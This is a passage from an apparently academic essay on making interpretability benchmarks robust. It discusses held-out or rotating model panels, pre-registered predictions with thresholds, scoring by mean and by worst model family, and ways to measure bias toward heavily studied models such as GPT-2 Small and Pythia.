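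Chance may explain much of the diet result. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. A model that chose at random in 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so 69% of chance findings would disappear on the next model. Rerunning the same model with new pairs might also have removed many of them. The result is therefore good evidence that the protocol stops chance findings, but weaker evidence that it stops methods tuned to one model's real peculiarities.

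Their advice on eligibility applies directly to interpretability. The rule should name the eligible families, set thresholds anyone can check, and specify in advance what happens if a new family appears or a model fails the entry test. An interpretability benchmark should also require a family that entrants could not have used for development. Otherwise the first eligible model may be a minor update of a model they know well.

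In one sample of chat models from four companies, the average wait for the next release was 14.5 days. Waiting for an open-weight model from an unfamiliar family would probably take longer, and someone would then have to write code for it and train its SAEs. One advantage of waiting is that research agents can't recall findings about a model nobody has published on.

Organisers can keep a test model secret by training it and never releasing it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive pretraining, did something similar on a small scale. It trained models from three designated seeds and reserved them for registered predictions, without evaluating or inspecting them. This is an easy way to test whether a finding holds for a new seed, but not for a new model family, because the reserved models share the recipe of the others.

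Entrants can still learn about a secret model from their scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.05 and an entrant submits 50 equally good variants with independent errors, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.11 too high on average. Organisers should therefore limit the number of submissions. They also have to run the entrants' code themselves and restrict what it can report, since the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary may be enough to identify the model's family.

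Organisers can rotate the panel of test models, replacing some every year and releasing the retired ones for development. Scores from different years then come from different models. Suppose method A scores 0.60 on the 2026 panel, and method B scores 0.55 on the 2027 panel. B looks worse, but if A scores 0.50 on the 2027 panel, B is the better method. Organisers therefore need to rerun a few old methods at every rotation, and replacing only a quarter of the panel at a time reduces the work.

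A rotating panel of models, with each new model released after the submission deadline, seems the best choice for a benchmark with steady funding. A group without steady funding can still hold out whole model families, as long as it treats the first round of results as the most trustworthy.

### Stating predictions before the test

Even with a held-out model, researchers can decide what counts as success after seeing the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it identifies the same mechanism across runs and small changes to the input, and predictive if it implies what should happen under conditions nobody has tested yet. The paper rates four common kinds of method (SAEs, concept bottleneck models,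 attention analysis and probing) and concludes that none currently meets all three standards. These ratings are judgements unsupported by measurements, and a good study could do better than its method's rating.

Testing predictions can distinguish between explanations that fit the existing data equally well. In an example from Lee and colleagues, suppose a neuron makes a translation model use masculine Spanish words, and every doctor in the training data is male. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Both explanations fit the training data, but they make different predictions for a female doctor, so that is the case to test. Lee and colleagues apply this reasoning to new inputs, but it also works for new models. Two explanations of the IOI circuit may both fit GPT-2 Small but predict different effects for an ablation in OLMo.

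A prediction needs a numerical threshold as well as a direction. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that when a claim misses a threshold fixed in advance, researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. For instance, a researcher might predict that removing the heads that attend to the repeated name will change a model's top answer. After seeing Xu's result for OLMoE, where the right name's lead fell but the top answer stayed the same, the researcher could redescribe the prediction as a success. Registering two predictions beforehand, that the lead will fall and that the top answer will change, would give one success and one failure, which is more informative.

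A usable prediction for a held-out model might be that ablating the four heads that attend most to the repeated name will cut the correct name's lead by at least 30%, and by at least twice as much as ablating four random heads from the same layers. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple forecast, such as the average result on the public models, because a prediction that would hold for any transformer doesn't test the explanation.

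A benchmark also needs to specify the analysis, since different circuit-finding methods can produce different circuits in the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that researchers list every combination of analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, then report the share that leads to the most common claim. If 80 of 100 combinations agree, the share is 80%, and the claim would fail a 90% standard. It is unclear whether the proposal generalizes, because its evidence comes from one task in one model. A replication on Pythia-160M is planned but has not been run. Running 100 analyses on each of eight models would take a lot of compute, so a benchmark might test a random sample of the combinations.

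Benchmarks should publish failed predictions alongside successful ones. *Natural Ungrokking* adds a third category for predictions it could not score because the measurement or intervention failed a validity check, and never counts these as passed or failed. An interpretability benchmark could use the same category when, for instance, an ablation damages the model's performance on ordinary text so badly that its effect on the task can't be interpreted.

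Registering predictions in advance is practical even for fairly large studies. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examined cases in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. The study covered one model from each of five families on two kinds of maths problem. The researchers fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring 2,253 new cases, and 23 of the 29 checks passed. All five models mostly settled on the wrong sign in the last quarter of their layers, but steering corrected from 4% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. Steering worked in four of the families but almost never in Phi-4, where about 15 layers wrote the sign redundantly.

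Where the sign was decided would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether steering would work. But Agarwal and colleagues had chosen the layers and directions using earlier cases from the same five models, so their new cases tested only whether the results held for new problems. Testing whether they held for a new model would have required a sixth model family.

### The mean and the worst family

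The most obvious score is the mean. It should be taken within each model family first and then across families, so that a developer with four models on the panel doesn't count four times. Even then, the mean can fail to describe any of the models. In Xu's study, removing previous-token heads changed IOI accuracy by −82 points in Pythia 1B, +6 in OLMo 1B and +26 in OLMoE. A reader given only the mean, −17, would infer a modest loss in all three. Similarly, *DEPART* (2026), which studies why language models do better in some languages than in others, found that how finely tokenizers split words had opposing effects in different models, and the pooled estimate was near zero.

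A benchmark should report the score for the worst family as well as the mean. Suppose method A scores 0.70 in all eight families, while method B scores 0.95 in seven and 0.05 in the eighth. B has the higher mean, 0.84 against 0.70, and might reasonably be chosen by someone who wants to learn about typical models. But someone who has to check an unfamiliar model for dangerous behaviour should probably prefer A, because B may fail completely without warning.

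The worst score is biased, however, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below its true value. If a method works equally well in eight families and each score has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest score will be about 0.07 below the true value on average. With 20 families, it will be about 0.09 below, so the same method looks worse on a larger panel. Designers can correct for this by using half of the prompts to identify the worst family and the other half to score it.

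Both scores need a rule for missing results, since entrants often skip the larger models. If the mean covers only the models an entrant chose to run, entrants can raise their mean by skipping difficult models. Organisers could give each skipped model the score of a random baseline, but exclude models to which the claim doesn't apply.

### Does attention cause the gap?

A third score is the gap between heavily and lightly studied models:

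gap = mean score on heavily studied models − mean score on lightly studied models

We would expect a positive gap if researchers had tuned their methods to the popular models, but a gap can also arise without any tuning. Suppose a method's score falls by 0.05 each time model size doubles, and the heavily studied models have 1 billion parameters while the others have 8 billion. Those three doublings produce a gap of 0.15 even if research attention has no effect. Differences in age or design can also produce a gap, as can selection for legibility.

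The gap is also very imprecise when the panel is small. With one heavily studied model and seven others, each from its own family, the example's standard deviations give a standard error of √(0.05 + 0.05/7), or 0.24. A gap of 0.15 could then easily arise by chance.

To separate research attention from the other causes, researchers can compare a popular model with close copies that few people have studied. They can use the Pythia seeds that Trott studied, which include nine for each of four sizes. Neither size nor design can explain a difference between seeds of the same size. Researchers would first use the attention index to confirm that the other seeds are much less studied than the standard release, then score a method on all of them. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the standard release and the average of nine others has a standard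 error of about 0.11. Averaging over all four sizes halves this, which is enough to detect a bias of roughly 0.10 or more.

This comparison detects tuning to one trained network. It will miss tuning to the Pythia design as a whole, because a method tuned that way will do equally well on every seed.

Organisers could detect that broader bias with an experiment in which they decide which models receive attention. They would take two little-studied models from different families, similar in size and age, and randomly assign each entrant one of them for development. After the deadline, they would score every method on both. The numbers below are invented:

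| Entrants developed their methods on | Score on model A | Score on model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |

If the choice of development model had no effect, the two differences would be about equal. Their average, 0.12, is how much easier model A is for everyone. Half the gap between them, 0.08, is the advantage a method gains on the model its developers used. Random assignment matters because entrants would otherwise tend to choose the model that already suited their kind of method.

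The experiment would measure the bias from a few months of development, but researchers have had years to adapt their tools to GPT-2 Small. An advantage of 0.08 would therefore probably underestimate the bias for the most studied models. An advantage near zero would not show that results on those models are unbiased, unless the experiment had enough entrants to rule out a small bias that could build up over time.
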